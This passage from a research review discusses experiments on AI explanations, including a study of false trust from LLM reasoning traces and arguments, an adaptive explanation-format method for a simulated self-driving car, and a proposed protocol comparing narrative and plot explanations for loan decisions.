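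The experiment also suggests that an explanation can be improved without changing its format, by building the model on more familiar features. Doing so barely changed accuracy in the smoking task (75.5% and 75.4% for the two models, averaged over smokers and non-smokers). A bank might improve its explanations more by replacing an obscure input than by rewriting the sentence about it.

### Arguments for and against an answer

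An explanation could also include reasons to doubt the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high-school graduates and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants were meant to be able to follow an explanation of the problems but not solve them on their own. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

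One of five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either R1's reasoning trace (the text it produced before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the arguments afterwards. The table below adds a column for the difference between the first two, which shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

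| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Correct judgments | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% | – |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 72.4% |

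In the study by Palod and colleagues, people judged as many answers correctly with a reasoning trace as with two-sided arguments, and every kind of explanation did better than none. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. A text that only persuaded people would make them accept right and wrong answers more often by similar amounts. With the trace, people accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often and wrong answers slightly less often.

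The description fits the one-sided argument best, since it was the only explanation that increased acceptance of wrong answers. But it increased acceptance of right answers more, by 13.6 points compared with 3.8. Palod and colleagues also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Explanations helped by this measure too, since false trust was 47.3% with no explanation, 43.9% with the one-sided argument, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided arguments.

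All of these comparisons are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, and the main text reports no significance tests. By a rough calculation, the 7.3-point advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation has a margin of error of about 14 points, even before accounting for each person having made several judgments.

The best explanation to show would also depend on how often the model is right. When half the answers are wrong, people judge them equally well with the trace and with the two-sided arguments. If a model were right 90% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would judge about 72% correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided arguments, because the two-sided arguments would lead them to reject more right answers. Acceptance rates would probably change with a better model, but the trade-off between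 catching wrong answers and rejecting right ones would remain. Two-sided arguments seem most promising where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

A designer who relied on helpfulness ratings would have chosen the one-sided argument. Participants were asked to rate how well the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to this argument, which another model had written afterwards, and the lowest to R1's own reasoning trace, though Palod and colleagues stress that a trace isn't necessarily faithful either. When participants rated a trace as helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged 55.8% of answers correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The ratings may have depended a lot on whether participants believed the answer.

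### Choosing a format for each person

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* did compare words with feature attributions, though the researchers wrote all the explanations by hand. Thirty people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with hidden roadblocks. At each junction, the car suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a feature-importance map that highlighted parts of the scene, or a decision tree of yes/no questions leading to the suggestion.

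About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Participants had learned beforehand that certain irrelevant reasons, such as the weather, were a sign of a wrong suggestion.

They ranked sentences first, maps second and trees last. They also accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with maps, so here the popular format was better for decisions too. However, a larger share of their mistakes came one after another with sentences and maps than with trees. The researchers suggest that trees make mistakes easier to see and correct. But trees took longer to read.

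This is evidence in favour of words, but for an unusual task. Participants only had to find a reason they had learned to associate with mistakes, and it is probably easier to spot the word "weather" in a sentence than to notice the wrong object highlighted in a picture. A loan officer using a faulty credit model has no such known reasons to look for.

The averages also hide differences between people. *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023) reports early results from 17 people in what seems to be the same experiment. More than a quarter performed best with a format other than sentences, and several did worst with the format they liked most.

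The researchers therefore designed a method that chooses a format for each person at each junction. It keeps two records for every format: how often the person took a wrong turn with it, and how often they said that they didn't want to see it again. Each record gives every format *m* a score

$$v_m = -\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{n_m^{-}\,n_m}{n_m^{+}}$$

Here *n*<sub>m</sub> is the number of times the person has used the format, *n*<sub>m</sub><sup>−</sup> and *n*<sub>m</sub><sup>+</sup> are the numbers of bad and good results, and *K* is the number of formats with at least one bad result. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose someone has used each format ten times and made four mistakes with maps, one with sentences and none with trees. The probabilities based on her performance record are then 2% for maps, 36% for sentences and 62% for trees.

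The method then mixes the probabilities from the preference record (*d*<sub>P</sub>) with those from the performance record (*d*<sub>T</sub>):

$$d_B = \lambda\,d_P + (1-\lambda)\,d_T$$

The weight λ depends on whether the person seems about to make a mistake. A neural network predicts which way they will turn. If the predicted turn is the best one, λ is the probability the network gives it. Otherwise, λ is 1 minus that probability. Suppose the same driver's feedback gives maps 70%, sentences 20% and trees 10%.

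| Prediction for the next turn | λ | Map | Sentence | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best turn, 90% likely | 0.9 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| A wrong turn, 90% likely | 0.1 | 9% | 34% | 57% |

She usually gets the maps she likes when she seems safe, and a format that works better for her when she doesn't.

Sixty other people each tried this balanced method and one of four alternatives. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions and took fewer unnecessary steps with the balanced method than when the car considered only their preferences, but they gave the car that followed their preferences more positive feedback during the drive. This is some of the most direct evidence in the field that giving people the explanations they ask for can lead to worse decisions. Each comparison included only about 15 people, however, if the researchers divided them equally.

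The balanced method also did better than choosing a format at random, but not significantly better than considering performance alone or giving everyone sentences. It would therefore help mainly when nobody knows in advance which format works best.

The method would be difficult to use outside a simulation, because the best turn must already be known before it can predict a mistake. A lender that knew the right decision on every file wouldn't need a loan officer to catch the model's errors. The lender could still use the idea when training loan officers, by giving each officer old files with known outcomes and finding out which explanation format helps her most.

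### A protocol for comparing a narrative with a plot

None of these experiments compares a narrative with an equally informative plot while measuring liking, understanding and error detection separately. The following design would make that comparison for loan decisions.

**Start with a model whose reasoning is known.** As Rong and colleagues warn in their survey, a study with unfaithful explanations may measure only a placebo effect. A simple weighted sum avoids the problem, because the correct scores follow from the weights. Suppose that, with amounts in thousands of euros, the model's score is

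$$0.30 + 0.01\,(\text{income} - 20) - 0.01\,(\text{debt} - 7)$$

where 20 and 7 are the averages. An applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 15 gets +0.22 for income, −0.08 for debt and a total of 0.44. A real test would use around five inputs, so that participants couldn't guess the rule immediately.

**Put the same content in both formats.** The researchers first list every fact that participants should receive, then express each one in both ways.

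| Fact | Plot | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A line from 0.30 to 0.44, with a mark at 0.50 | "The average score is 0.30. This applicant scored 0.44, and approval needs 0.50." |
| Income | A bar of +0.22 labelled "42,000 (average 20,000)" | "An income of 42,000, compared with an average of 20,000, raised the score by 0.22." |
| Debt | A bar of −0.08 labelled "15,000 (average 7,000)" | "A debt of 15,000, compared with an average of 7,000, lowered it by 0.08." |

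If the narrative gives a cause or advice, the same information appears as a caption on the plot. Before recruiting participants, the researchers check every bar and sentence against the known scores. They can check the narratives automatically, with a method like the one by He and Martens, but they should also read the texts themselves to look for invented causes.

The study should have four groups. One sees only the model's recommendation, one sees the plot, one sees the narrative, and one sees both the plot and the narrative. The fourth group is included because text combined with a saliency map did well in some of the chest X-ray cases. Each person sees only one version until the end, as a loan applicant or officer normally would.

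The study must test understanding before participants see false explanations, which would teach them the wrong rule. Participants first study eight applicants with accurate explanations. Then, without seeing any explanations, they predict the model's decisions on new applicants and on familiar ones whose income or debt has been changed.

Participants then decide on 24 old loan applications for which the bank knows whether the borrower repaid. They earn a bonus for each correct decision but don't learn the outcomes until the end. Some recommendations are wrong, and some explanations are false.

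| | Accurate explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 12 files | 4 files |
| Wrong recommendation | 6 files | 2 files |

A quarter of the explanations in each row are false, so participants can't tell from a false explanation whether the recommendation is right. The errors are the same in both formats. For the applicant above, a false version could give income +0.02 and debt +0.12. The total is still 0.44, so participants can't find the error by checking the sum. Two of the wrong recommendations should come from corrupted files, such as one containing another customer's debt, because unusual inputs caused the most trouble in the electricity study.

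The researchers count separately how often each group follows right and wrong recommendations.

**Participants should be asked about false explanations separately.** After making their decisions, they see eight of the files again, four with false explanations, and say which explanations misdescribe the model. Asking this earlier would make them suspicious. Half of each group also gets the model's formula, to test whether people miss errors only because they lack information.

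A study should measure liking last, and in two ways. Participants first rate the version they used. They then see a plot and a narrative for the same applicant and choose between them. The study needs both measures because the version with higher ratings may not be the one more participants choose.

The experiment would need more participants than most experiments in this field. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% in one group to 40% in the other, researchers would need about 115 people per group, if each person saw eight wrong recommendations and one person's answers correlated at 0.2. With four wrong recommendations per person, as in the study by Palod and colleagues, they would need about 154 per group. They could use language models to test the wording and instructions beforehand, but shouldn't count the models' answers toward the sample size.
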